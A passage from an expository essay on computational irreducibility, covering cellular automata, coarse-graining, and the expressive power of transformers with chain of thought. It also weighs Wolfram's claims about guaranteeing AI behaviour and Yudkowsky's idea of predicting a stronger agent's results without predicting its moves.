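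This doesn't exclude a reduction from $t$ steps to $\sqrt{t}$, and it concerns the worst starting rows, which may be rare. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) infers from the universality of Rule 110 that finding a cell in row $N$ requires simulating every step in sequence, "without shortcuts". That doesn't follow, and taken literally it is false for every elementary rule. We could list the middle two cells after two steps for each of the 64 possible strings of six cells, then use the list to advance any row two steps at a time.

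Even the runs that make Rule 110 universal have large shortcuts. The running times in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) imply that Rule 110 takes on the order of $t^2 \log t$ steps to simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine. Anyone who recognises the encoding can run the original machine instead and get the answer in $t$ steps.

Still, the efficient simulation and the time hierarchy theorem together rule out a shortcut for Rule 110 as good as Rule 90's. If a method could predict Rule 110 from every starting row with work that grew only as a power of the row's length and of the number of *digits* in $t$, we could translate any long computation into Rule 110 and skip nearly all of it, which the theorem shows is impossible. So one elementary rule is provably irreducible, in the weak sense that no method saves an enormous amount of work in every case. Rule 30 has not been proved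 universal, so this argument can't be applied to it.

### Undecidability and chaos

Irreducibility is also different from undecidability. Whether a particular cell of Rule 110 will be 1 after a million steps is decidable, however much work it takes, because we can run the steps and look. According to *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024), it is undecidable whether a certain travelling pattern, which Cook labelled F, will ever appear under the same rule, given the middle part of the starting row. The paper also notes that a cellular automaton has no built-in way to halt, so the question has to be about an event like this instead.

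In a chaotic system, small errors grow. A forecaster who is slightly wrong about today's weather will be very wrong about next month's, even with the right equations and a fast computer. But Rule 30's centre column is hard to predict even though we know the starting row exactly and so have no error to begin with.

Rule 170 has the opposite combination. Each cell copies its right-hand neighbour, so the whole row moves one place to the left at every step. This gives an exact shortcut, because a cell's value after $t$ steps is the starting value $t$ places to its right. But the shift is also a textbook example of chaos, and an observer who can see only a hundred cells to the right of a given cell can't predict that cell beyond step 100. To predict further, she needs to see more of the starting row, whereas somebody stuck on Rule 30 needs more computation.

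### Attempts at a definition

Tabatabaei Ghomi compares some possible answers to the question of what a proof that Rule 30 is irreducible would have to establish, using the example of a colony of bacteria that starts with one and doubles every generation. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs $2^n - 1$ additions to reach generation $n$. One that doubles the total each time needs $n$ doublings. One that uses the formula $2^n$ needs only about $\log n$ operations, because it doesn't compute the generations in between.

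Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), uses this last difference. Roughly, a function $f$ is irreducible if every efficient program for $f(n)$ has to compute $f(1), f(2), \ldots, f(n-1)$, or values so close to them that recovering them takes hardly any work. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) limits that work to at most on the order of $1/n$ of the time that the step-by-step computation takes to reach $f(n)$. Zwirn and Delahaye proved that if a process is irreducible in this sense, no computation of its $n$th state is faster than simulating it.

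The theorem applies to anything that meets the definition, but it is hard to show that anything interesting does. Krumm and Müller point out that the definition depends on many choices of detail and that it isn't clear how many functions satisfy it. *Explaining Emergence* itself writes of "candidates" for irreducibility. Earlier work mentioned in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) also suggests that whether a problem is irreducible depends on how one represents it.

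Krumm and Müller, who are interested in free will, ask what a predictor must contain, regardless of how fast it is. They imagine a cook, John, who on some mornings remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. A computer locked in a safe has a complete scan of John and his apartment from the night before, and correctly predicts what he will cook. They conjecture that, in most such cases, something in the computer must correspond to his memory of his wife. In their version of computational irreducibility, a universal machine can reproduce what most programs do only by some form of step-by-step simulation, even if it is allowed to take far longer than the original program.

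They call this "computational sourcehood". They found that a standard textbook design for a universal machine works this way, but could not settle whether all universal machines must. If the conjecture is true, a machine that can predict any agent perfectly will typically have to run something very like a copy of the agent. The conjecture does not cover a machine that predicts only roughly what John eats, or only whether he eats at all.

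### Coarse-graining

Physicists rarely want to know the position of every molecule in a gas, and they can predict its pressure without that information. In 2004 Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether the large-scale behavior of irreducible cellular automata can also be predicted without tracking every cell. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* gave a fuller account in 2006.

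Their method is to cut the row into blocks of $N$ cells and replace each block by a single cell, using a fixed table $P$ that loses some information. They then look for a simpler rule $g$ that predicts the coarse row. If $f$ is one step of the original rule, then for every possible row $a$ they require

$$P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a)).$$

Running the original for $N$ steps and then blurring the result must give exactly the same row as blurring first and then running the simple rule for one step. The coarse forecast therefore leaves out detail but is never wrong.

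Rule 146 shows how this can work. It makes a cell 1 if the cell and its neighbours read 001, 100 or 111, and the result looks random. Take blocks of three cells, and let $P$ turn 111 into 1 and every other block into 0. Checking each case shows that Rule 146 produces three adjacent 1s only from five adjacent 1s. Those five need seven in the row before, and those seven need nine. So a block will be all 1s three steps from now exactly when it and both its neighbours are all 1s now. For blocks, this is Rule 128, a very simple rule in which a cell is 1 only if it and both neighbours were 1. Each stretch of 1s loses a cell at both ends per step, so a stretch of 100 blocks will be gone after 50 steps of Rule 128, or 150 steps of Rule 146.

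Israeli and Goldenfeld also altered a small part of the starting row for Rule 146 without changing the blurred row. The difference spread through the fine pattern without limit, but the blurred pattern stayed the same.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four classes. The 16 they could not coarse-grain are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants of each made by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both. They suspected that they had failed on these only for lack of computing power. There are $2^{2^N}$ ways to map blocks of $N$ cells to single cells, so they could try them all only up to $N = 4$.

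Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, found a way to rule out most candidate maps early. On a laptop, they searched exhaustively for coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to $N = 7$ cells, where there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ candidate maps for each pair of rules. They found 56 new coarse-grainings with blocks of five or six cells and none with blocks of seven. They still found none for the same 16 rules, and it is not known whether those rules can be coarse-grained at all.

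The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld regarded as proven irreducible (they counted universality as sufficient), and its most dramatic simplification is to Rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 in one step. Rule 110 never produces the string 01010, so if each block of five cells is marked 1 when it reads 01010 and 0 otherwise, the coarse row is all 0s from the first coarse step onwards. This correctly predicts that 01010 won't come back, but nothing more, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial. Their other coarse-grainings of Rule 110 keep much more detail. With blocks of 12 cells, they could merge away about 28% of the 4,096 possible blocks, but what remained was still as complex as Rule 110.

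They had a better example in a universal automaton with 14 states per cell, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, who left parts of its rule table unspecified. When those parts are filled in suitably, a four-state version, in which every cell just keeps its value, correctly tracks three kinds of persistent structure and omits everything else.

A forecaster can use only coarse descriptions whose maps satisfy the equation, and each automaton has its own set of these. There is an exact shortcut for someone who wants to know about 01010 in Rule 110, but there may be none for the pattern the forecaster cares about. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested thousands of random rules and found evidence that almost every automaton has some coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. This is partly because large blocks nearly always include some string that the rule never produces, so the finding is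 less encouraging than it first appears.

Yampolskiy cites the 2004 result as a practical demonstration of predictability. I think it is fairer to say it shows that irreducibility and predictability are compatible.

### Does irreducibility guarantee unpredictability?

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility, on any of the usual readings, can't show that a phenomenon is unpredictable in the sense scientists care about, because they never predict everything forever with perfect precision. If irreducibility comes from the halting problem, it rules out only a single method that works in every case. If it means that no program has a better growth rate, the guarantee holds only in the long run. In his example, a program with a worse growth rate is faster until generation 10, so it could predict the other's output up to then. If it means that an exact answer takes too much computation, an approximation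 that takes less may still be good enough.

He treats prediction as a matter of degree, and illustrates this with the Brier score, which weather forecasters use:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}(p_{ij} - E_{ij})^2.$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability the forecaster gives to outcome $j$ on occasion $i$, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 if that outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 2 when there are two outcomes. A forecaster who is right on six days out of ten scores 0.48 if she claims 60% confidence each time and 0.66 if she claims 90%.

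This seems right, but a system that isn't guaranteed to be unpredictable may still be unpredictable. A forecaster who says "50%" for every cell in the centre column of Rule 30, without running the rule, gets a Brier score of 0.5, and nobody has published a fast method that reliably does better. Grading forecasts by accuracy doesn't help her if doing any better than guessing takes as much computation as getting the exact answer. Cryptographers rely on functions that they believe have this property, where no feasible method guesses the next bit noticeably better than chance. This property is different from having no exact shortcut, and it would need its own proof.

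Tabatabaei Ghomi also overstates the coarse-graining result when he writes that irreducibility disappears in a coarse-grained view however we define it. Nobody has found such a view for Rule 30, and the irreducibility of Rule 110 disappears only if we ignore nearly everything the rule does.

### Pockets of reducibility and a test with neural networks

Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems are partly predictable. According to the Wolfram Institute essay, every such system has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that people can work out with limited effort, and science mostly consists of finding them.

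Even Rule 30 has pockets of reducibility that we can find by hand. Counting from the left edge of the pattern, the first cell in each new row is 0 XOR (0 OR 1), which is always 1. The second is 0 XOR (1 OR something), which is also always 1. From row 2 onwards, the third cell is 1 XOR (1 OR something), which is 0, and the fourth is the opposite of the fourth cell in the row above, so it is 0 in even rows and 1 in odd rows. We therefore know that row 1,000,000 begins 1100 without computing any of the rows before it. However, this pocket is at the edge, and Wolfram's prizes are for the centre. He admits that nobody knows in advance how much the pockets in a given system will matter for the things people care about.

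In the essay, Wolfram tested whether neural networks could discover pockets of reducibility. He trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters to continue a cellular automaton 64 cells wide from the top half of each of 32 million examples. It was usually right where the pattern was simple. Where the pattern was complicated, it was often "vaguely right" but missed the details, and after a small error its later rows got worse. More training helped, but by less and less. He noted some sudden improvements and couldn't rule out more.

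Wolfram also trained a small network on 10 million pictures of an automaton to compress each picture into two numbers and reconstruct it. The reconstructions were very approximate at best. Another network, trained to predict how three bodies move under one another's gravity, did fairly well on simple paths and worse on tangled ones. He takes this as further evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible, and says that sensitivity to the starting positions isn't the main difficulty.

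These experiments are weak evidence for irreducibility. If a network had succeeded, it would have shown that a shortcut exists, but a failure may only mean that the network was too small or that its training method couldn't find the shortcut. A good control would be to train the same network on Rule 90 from random starting rows. Rule 90 has a shortcut for every cell, so if the network failed there too, we could learn very little about other rules from its failure on them.

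## Whether AI systems are computationally irreducible

Rule 30 is a one-line rule that involves no training. A large AI model has billions of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts automatically until the model's output is useful. Wolfram thinks irreducibility matters for these systems too, and that it limits what anyone can promise about them.

### Wolfram's argument about guarantees

Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, imagines someone who wants to set up an AI so that it will "never do anything bad". Written out, his argument is roughly this:

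1. To guarantee that a system will never do anything bad, we have to know in advance what it will do.
2. If the system is computationally irreducible, we can find out what it will do only by running it.
3. If its environment is irreducible, we have the same problem, because what the system does depends on what happens to it.
4. So no set of rules can exclude surprises. The only systematic way out is a system that doesn't use the full power of computation.

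He is equally doubtful about testing. An AI may pass all its tests, but we won't know how it will respond to a new kind of earthquake until one happens. He adds that nobody can prove that a human in charge won't do something crazy, either.

A program can pass many tests and still be wrong. Wolfram's *Towards a Theory of Bugs* describes a Turing machine with only four states that seems to add 1 to any number. It gets every number from 0 to 62 right, but turns 63 into 72.

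But the first step of the argument is false as it stands, because we can be sure of one property of a system without knowing everything it will do. The same essay gives an example, a cellular automaton that is supposed to turn any block of $n$ coloured cells into a block of $2n$. The pattern it makes on the way looks very complicated, but its right-hand boundary never moves right, so the pattern can't spread for ever. The cells inside follow elementary Rule 122, which never dies out completely, and this excludes the only way the pattern could have kept repeating. So the automaton always finishes and gives the right answer. Wolfram also tested a similar-looking automaton on blocks of up to 100,000 cells and found no errors, but he has no such argument for that one.

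Wolfram accepts that an irreducible AI may have some reducible features that we can be sure of. He still claims that irreducibility will prevent us from proving that an AI won't do anything "crazy", for any realistic definition of the word. That would follow only if none of the properties people care about were reducible, and he doesn't show this.

Some guarantees about an AI's behavior don't depend on how it works. In *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, Wolfram describes hesitating before he let ChatGPT run its own code on his computer. He said that if he stopped it from modifying any file, it couldn't do many things that would be useful to him. The restriction wouldn't make the model's computation any simpler, but the operating system would block every attempt to change a file, whatever computation led to it. The guarantee would therefore be as reliable as the operating system.

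An irreducible environment limits what engineers can guarantee about the results of an AI's actions more than what they can guarantee about the actions themselves. For example, they might prove that an AI in charge of a dam will never open more than two gates at once, but they can't prove that the valley will never flood, because that depends on the rain.

Guarantees can be hard to get even for programs that lack the full power of computation. Suppose a simple program opens a vault only if someone types in a correct solution to a particular enormous sudoku. We can easily predict what it will do with any given input, since checking a filled-in grid takes little work. But to guarantee that the vault will stay shut whatever anyone types, we would have to show that the puzzle has no solution, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for large puzzles in general.

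### One pass through a network

Wolfram writes in his essay that in most neural networks the input "ripples once through the system" to produce the output. Unless data can loop through the system repeatedly, he says, the computation is "quite shallow" and can't show irreducibility.

ChatGPT and similar language models are transformers, networks in which each layer can combine information from the whole text so far. A transformer with 100 layers performs 100 steps in sequence to produce each token (a word or part of a word), regardless of how long the question is.

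Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can solve in one pass only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of some fixed depth can solve these problems using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are 1, with the number of gates growing only polynomially with the length of the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results still place transformers in TC⁰ when they answer in one pass.

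For example, suppose a conjuror hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps cups many times, while someone lists the swaps in order. A person can find the ball by going through the list and keeping track of which cup it is under. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ doesn't contain this problem. If they are right, no single transformer can give the answer in one pass for lists of every length, though a large one might do so for all lists of 20 swaps.

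Even a shallow computation can be hard to predict for an observer who sees only its inputs and outputs. On standard assumptions, fixed-depth circuits can compute some of the random-looking functions that cryptographers rely on. But an observer who has a network's weights can run a pass in a fraction of a second.

### Feeding the output back

ChatGPT adds each new token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Wolfram suspected that this made ChatGPT, or at least a sufficiently expanded version of it, computationally universal in some formal sense. He thought it would need an extremely long text listing successive states of a Turing machine's tape, and he presumed that in practice ChatGPT did almost only shallow computation.

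Merrill and Sabharwal proved the formal part for an idealised transformer, which can imitate $t$ steps of a Turing machine with $t$ tokens of intermediate text, usually called a chain of thought. This is less text than Wolfram thought necessary. Each new token only has to record what the Turing machine changes in one step, and the network can retrieve the contents of the machine's current square from the last token that recorded a write there.

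How much this helps depends on how many tokens the transformer may write. For an input of $n$ symbols, a chain of thought of about $\log n$ tokens adds little. A chain of about $n$ tokens is enough to follow the cups or simulate any other device with a fixed number of internal states. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems that a transformer can solve with about $n^3$ tokens are too hard for any program to solve in $n^2$ steps. So the architecture can express irreducible computations, at least in the weak sense in which Rule 110 is irreducible. Doing so may require a lot of computation, since $n^3$ is a billion tokens for an input of 1,000 symbols. Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is likely to be impractical.

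This leaves open whether one transformer could take a shortcut through another's reasoning. A transformer can look back over all its earlier tokens each time it writes a new one, so one token may do the work of many steps on an ordinary computer. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that there is no general shortcut of this kind. For any reasonable budget of $r(n) \geq n$ tokens and any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small,

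$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}),$$

where $\mathrm{CoT}(r(n))$ is the class of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve with on the order of $r(n)$ tokens of reasoning. For example, some problems need more than $n^2$ tokens but no more than $n^{2.01}$.

The proof starts from a wider gap. Transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other with a known overhead, and together with the time hierarchy theorem this shows that $r^9$ tokens are more powerful than $r$. Now suppose that $r^{1+\varepsilon}$ tokens were no more powerful than $r$. If we pad an input with meaningless symbols, a token budget that was large for the original input becomes modest for the longer one. Le and colleagues use this to show that $r^{1+2\varepsilon}$ tokens would then be no more powerful than $r^{1+\varepsilon}$. Repeating this step shows that $r^9$ tokens would be no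 more powerful than $r$, which contradicts the initial gap.

These results all concern idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal, for example, let the precision of the network's arithmetic grow slowly with the text's length, whereas a real network has fixed precision. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues found that a chain of thought lets even fixed-precision transformers with a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems. The theorems also concern the hardest inputs to a problem, which may be very different from the questions people ask.

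### Does agency require irreducibility?

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) makes the bolder claim that any truly autonomous system must be unpredictable from outside. He calls an agent autonomous if its internal state isn't determined by its current input, its internal logic helps generate its actions, and it reads from and writes to its environment. He argues that an autonomous agent that aims to achieve arbitrary goals must be able to simulate any Turing machine, so some questions about its future are undecidable.

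To prove the first part, Azadi matches the states of a universal Turing machine with states of the agent and defines the agent's decision rule to copy the machine. This shows how to build one universal agent, but not that every autonomous agent is universal. A robot vacuum cleaner that alternates between turning left and right at walls meets the three conditions because it remembers its last turn, uses that memory to choose the next one, and senses and cleans the floor, yet it can't run arbitrary programs. Azadi could reply that a vacuum cleaner doesn't aim at arbitrary goals. But if "arbitrary goals" includes finishing any computation, the theorem assumes most of what it is meant to prove. His corollary also says that *every* autonomous system can perform irreducible computations, with no condition about goals.

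His definition of irreducibility has a worse problem. A process $P$ is irreducible if, for some constant $c$ and almost all inputs $i$,

$$K(P(i) \mid i) \geq T_P(i) - c,$$

where $T_P(i)$ is the number of steps that $P$ takes and $K(P(i) \mid i)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the output when given the input. But "run $P$ on this input" is such a program, and its length is the same for every input. So the left side can never exceed some fixed number, and the inequality holds only if the running time has a fixed limit too. Rule 30 fails the test, since a few lines of code will produce any row we ask for, however long they take to run. A program that always stops after ten steps passes.

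Even if some questions about every autonomous agent were undecidable, questions about what an agent will do within a fixed time, such as whether a robot vacuum cleaner will turn left at the next wall, would still be decidable.

### What trained models and agents do

The theorems about transformers describe what a network could compute with the right weights. There is much less evidence about whether training finds such weights. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 2023 finding by Dziri and colleagues that GPT-4 did worse on problems that require more sequential steps. This fits Wolfram's guess that the language models of the time did mostly shallow computation, but it doesn't show how deep the computations of later models go.

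The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 feed far more output back into their networks than ChatGPT did in 2023. An agent may work for hours, writing text, running commands, reading the results and keeping notes in files. If its network has 100 layers and it writes a million tokens, data can pass through up to 100 million layers in sequence.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (May 2025), Wolfram still described what brains and neural networks do as "distinctly weaker" than general computation. He noted that both can feed their output back in as input, but called this loop "limited" and pointed to the small capacity of human working memory. An agent that can store notes in files is much less limited in this respect. Wolfram also wrote that language models sometimes have to call on his company's software for irreducible computations.

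With tools like that, an agent can easily perform a computation that nobody knows how to shorten. It could write a program that runs Rule 30 for a million steps, then choose between two suppliers by the colour of the centre cell. Its choice would be as hard to predict as that cell. But few tasks require such a computation. An agent might use 50,000 tokens to search for the cheapest morning flight to Oslo, then book one that anyone with the timetable and the fares could have predicted.

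We could look for such shortcuts by giving only the task to a model that uses less compute than the agent, and measuring how often it predicts the agent's final answer. If it usually succeeded, most of the agent's work would be reducible for the purpose of predicting that answer. If it failed, we would learn less, as with Wolfram's attempts to train networks on automata.

Wolfram doesn't seem to have changed his mind about guarantees, but his 2025 essay puts more emphasis on what happens inside a network. In 2023 he said that a single pass was too shallow for irreducibility. In 2025 he listed "irreducible computation inside" among the features that matter in both brains and neural networks, and didn't explain how to reconcile the two statements. His publishing company reissued *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* as an ebook in the summer of 2026. That September, in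 *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, Wolfram (2026) praised language models for making connections across millions of papers, and wrote that they represent the ideas in those papers in a way we "don't yet scientifically understand".

### Looking inside

Engineers often look inside a machine to find out why it did something, but Wolfram argues that this won't work for an irreducible system. We could watch a few steps, but to find out what happened we would have to trace them all, and even then we shouldn't expect a "simple human narrative". If he is right, interpretability, the attempt to explain what a model does from its weights and internal activity, has a limit that better tools won't remove.

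A longer version of the argument compares trained networks to ecosystems. An ecologist may be able to forecast the mix of species in a forest, but not which seedling will fill the gap left by a fallen tree. On this view, researchers who trace individual circuits in a network are attempting the second kind of forecast. Even if they understood every circuit, they would have to run the network in its actual environment to see what it did. Coarser models of the agent would be more reliable, but researchers could use them to answer fewer questions.

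Wolfram's own qualification weakens this argument. Interpretability researchers often study a single pass through a network, which by his account is too shallow to be irreducible. A pass is hard to understand because it involves billions of multiplications. But researchers can record them all, and can repeat the pass with a small change to see its effect. The argument is stronger for an agent that runs for a long time, because there may be no quicker way to learn its millionth token than to generate the 999,999 before it.

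But rather than predict the millionth token, a researcher may want to know whether the network, while producing a false sentence, also contains a signal that the sentence is false. If such a signal exists and she can find it, she can read it without forecasting anything. We can't infer from irreducibility whether she will find it.

### What training selects for

Wolfram found many of his examples of irreducibility by searching all the small programs of a given type for surprising behaviour. AI models come from training, which repeatedly adjusts the weights towards output that people find useful, and that is mostly output that follows patterns they understand. Wolfram notes that an untrained network also produces text, but not text that anyone would find meaningful. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* he argues that brains cope with an irreducible world by exploiting pockets of reducibility,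 and that neural networks generalise in roughly the way people do. So we should expect a trained model to behave much more regularly than a random program of the same size.

This is a good reason to expect regular behaviour most of the time, but it doesn't guarantee it. Training corrects a network only on the cases that come up in training. The Turing machine that turns 63 into 72 would have made no errors in training if the examples had stopped at 62. Wolfram thinks that training puts together "lumps of irreducible computation" that happen to meet the objective, and that some of this computation can later "spurt out" as unexpected behaviour. This is plausible, but his evidence comes from small Turing machines and automata, and he reports no measurements on a trained network.

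Training also tends to reward results rather than the steps that lead to them. A chess program that learns by playing is rewarded for winning, not for choosing moves a spectator could foresee. Its results can therefore become more consistent while its moves become harder to predict.

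## Predicting what a smarter agent will achieve without predicting its moves

A spectator who knows that a chess program nearly always wins can expect it to win without understanding its moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built an argument on this in a series of blog posts in October 2008. He agreed with Vinge that we can't predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, but he argued that we can still know something about it.

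In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asked what he was predicting when he called Garry Kasparov a better chess player than "Mr. G", a grandmaster. Yudkowsky is a weak player. To guess either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief about Kasparov affected only his prediction of the outcome, which was that Kasparov would win. An immense number of final positions would fit that prediction, but a draw or a win for Mr. G would have proved it wrong.

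He also imagined a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each junction he can't tell whether the friend will turn left or right or go straight, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived elsewhere in the city and took a completely different route.

Most predictions work forwards from the present. Astronomers, for example, calculate where the planets will be from where they are now. Sometimes a formula lets us skip the steps in between, as it does for Rule 90, but the same formula can also give us any of those steps. Yudkowsky's prediction about the car works only for the end of the journey, and he can make it without knowing where the car started.

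### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Yudkowsky could predict a little about Kasparov's moves. He could guess that Kasparov was more likely to open with his king's pawn than with the pawn in front of his king's knight, and that he wouldn't allow checkmate on the next move. Suppose an observer like this gives a probability to every legal move in every position, and is well calibrated, so that moves she calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten. (She could be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about chess. If there are 37 legal moves, she can give each of them 1/37.) Now suppose a computer chooses its moves at random, using exactly her probabilities. Yudkowsky first described such a player with Kasparov as the champion. In a later version, the champion is Deep Blue and the randomised player is called RandomBlue.

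In every position, the observer makes the same forecast for RandomBlue's next move as for Deep Blue's. But she expects to lose badly to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily. RandomBlue is worse at chess than she is, because she always plays the best move she can find, while RandomBlue plays that move only some of the time and occasionally plays a terrible one.

Her view of Deep Blue is an example of Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure what a capable agent will do next but confident of the result. As a chess program improves, she becomes less able to predict its moves and more certain that it will win.

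If her reasoning powers were unlimited, she couldn't make the same forecast for every move and opposite forecasts for the game. Write $m_1, \ldots, m_n$ for the opponent's moves, and suppose for simplicity that she has decided in advance how she will reply to each of them. Then the probability of a whole game is

$$P(m_1, \ldots, m_n) = P(m_1)\,P(m_2 \mid m_1) \cdots P(m_n \mid m_1, \ldots, m_{n-1}).$$

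Each factor on the right is a forecast of one move, given the moves before it. Every factor is the same for Deep Blue as for RandomBlue, so every possible game has the same probability against either opponent. The rules of chess determine who wins each game, so her chance of winning must also be the same. A reasoner who could compute this sum would have to either improve her forecasts of Deep Blue's moves or stop expecting it to do better than RandomBlue.

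But nobody can do the sum, because 20 possible moves on each of 40 turns give about $10^{52}$ sequences to add up. The observer expects Deep Blue to win because she knows how it was built and how it has played, but she can't turn that knowledge into better probabilities for each move.

Outside chess, even a perfect reasoner can be in a similar situation if she lacks some ordinary fact. Suppose she doesn't know a safe's four-digit code. She gives each digit a probability of one in ten at every press, whether the owner or a toddler is at the keypad. She still expects the owner to open the safe, and expects the toddler to fail 9,999 times in 10,000. These predictions are consistent because the owner's choices depend on the code and the toddler's don't. The drive to the airport is similar, since the friend knows the streets. In chess, the observer doesn't know which moves are good. The rules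 she knows determine this, but she can't work it out, so she has to treat it as an unknown fact, like the safe's code.

This is also why the same surprising move can be good or bad news for her, depending on which opponent plays it. Suppose she thinks there is a 3% chance that a certain queen sacrifice wins by force, and that otherwise it loses. If she is sure that Deep Blue would play it if and only if it wins, she should also give Deep Blue a 3% chance of playing it. When Deep Blue does play it, her probability that it wins jumps from 3% to 100%. RandomBlue plays it 3% of the time whether it wins or not, so when RandomBlue plays it, her probability stays at 3% and she can probably take the queen safely.

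Most opponents fall in between. If a strong player would play the sacrifice 90% of the time when it works and 0.1% of the time when it doesn't, seeing it should raise her probability that it works to about 97%. If the second figure is 5%, her probability should rise only to about 36%. The opponent's alternatives also matter. A strong player who gives up a queen for no obvious reason in a comfortable position has probably seen something, but one who does so in a hopeless position may just be desperate.

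LeelaPieceOdds is a chess engine designed to beat people even when it starts a piece or more down. Playing it gives people a lot of practice at predicting what a stronger player will achieve without predicting its moves. They often feel they should be winning but can't find a way to use their advantage. They would judge their chances better if they also considered that a much stronger player chose to steer the game into that position.

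Being hard to predict doesn't by itself show intelligence. A chess beginner who moves at random is also hard to predict, and the more his moves surprise us, the more confident we are of beating him. A commenter on *Aiming at the Target* (2008), another post in Yudkowsky's series, argued that Kasparov would find a weak player's moves harder to predict than the weak player would find Kasparov's. Kasparov could be sure that his opponent would leave a piece hanging sooner or later, but he wouldn't know when.

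### The moves and the result, in bits

We can put rough numbers on the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. If there are $N$ equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty is $\log_2 N$ bits. An observer who thinks that 20 moves are equally likely on each of an agent's 40 turns has

$$40 \log_2 20 \approx 173 \text{ bits}$$

of uncertainty about the moves.

For the result, we can use the Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings. A player rated $d$ points above her opponent has an expected score of

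$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. At a gap of 800 points the expected score is 0.99. If we treat that as a 99% chance of winning and a 1% chance of losing, the uncertainty about the result is

$$-0.99 \log_2 0.99 - 0.01 \log_2 0.01 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}.$$

The observer is about two thousand times as uncertain about the moves as about the result, at least when she measures both in bits.

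This example simplifies several things. The number of legal moves isn't always 20, and anyone who knows chess can see that some legal moves are silly. Games vary in length, and the calculation leaves out the opponent's moves. An expected score of 0.99 might also mean 98% wins and 2% draws, which would make the uncertainty about the result 0.14 bits. Players 800 points apart seldom meet in serious games, so the formula is less well tested for gaps that large.

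A more important problem is that an agent that chose each move at random from 20 would lose. The observer gets the 173 bits by adding up her uncertainty one move at a time, without using her belief that the agent will win. Suppose she could use that belief, and that only one random sequence in a million would beat this opponent. Becoming 99% sure of a win would then remove about 20 bits, leaving about 153 bits of uncertainty about the moves. So even a perfect reasoner who is nearly certain of the result could learn very little from it about which moves the agent will make.

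Her confidence about the result also depends heavily on the gap in skill:

| Rating gap | Expected score | Uncertainty about the result, ignoring draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov falls near the top of the table. Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides from the University at Buffalo. That is 58% of the points, which corresponds to a gap of about 58 rating points, though six games are far too few to measure the gap well. Someone who had known this gap in advance would still have had 0.98 bits of uncertainty about any one game. She couldn't have predicted Deep Blue's moves, and she could hardly have predicted its results either. She could have predicted much more confidently that it would beat Yudkowsky.

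### Thermostats, pinball and the intentional stance

Yudkowsky called it remarkable that we can predict the end of a process but not its steps. One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* replied that this was unremarkable, because every control system works that way. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he knows roughly how warm the room will be as long as the thermostat keeps working, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

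A thermostat varies its actions to keep the temperature steady, and I think this is the best short explanation of why outcome prediction works. A list of turns won't get a driver to the airport if one of the roads is closed, but a driver who knows where he is going will find another way. An observer who knows that the driver can do this can predict that he will arrive without knowing about the roadworks.

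Another commenter asked whether gravity must be a genius, since we can't calculate a pinball's path but we know that the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. The replies pointed out that if we knew the probability of each bounce, we could prove from those probabilities alone that the ball will reach the bottom, so we don't need to assume it has a goal. The ball is like RandomBlue. A chess player will also give up a queen to force checkmate, whereas water doesn't flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later.

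A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the post, thought that the unpredictability of the steps was superfluous to the idea. He is right that predicting the outcome doesn't require it. If Yudkowsky could foresee every turn his friend would take, he would be at least as sure of reaching the airport. But he would no longer need to think about what his friend wants, because he could trace the route on a map. Knowing an agent's goal is most useful to an observer who can't predict its steps.

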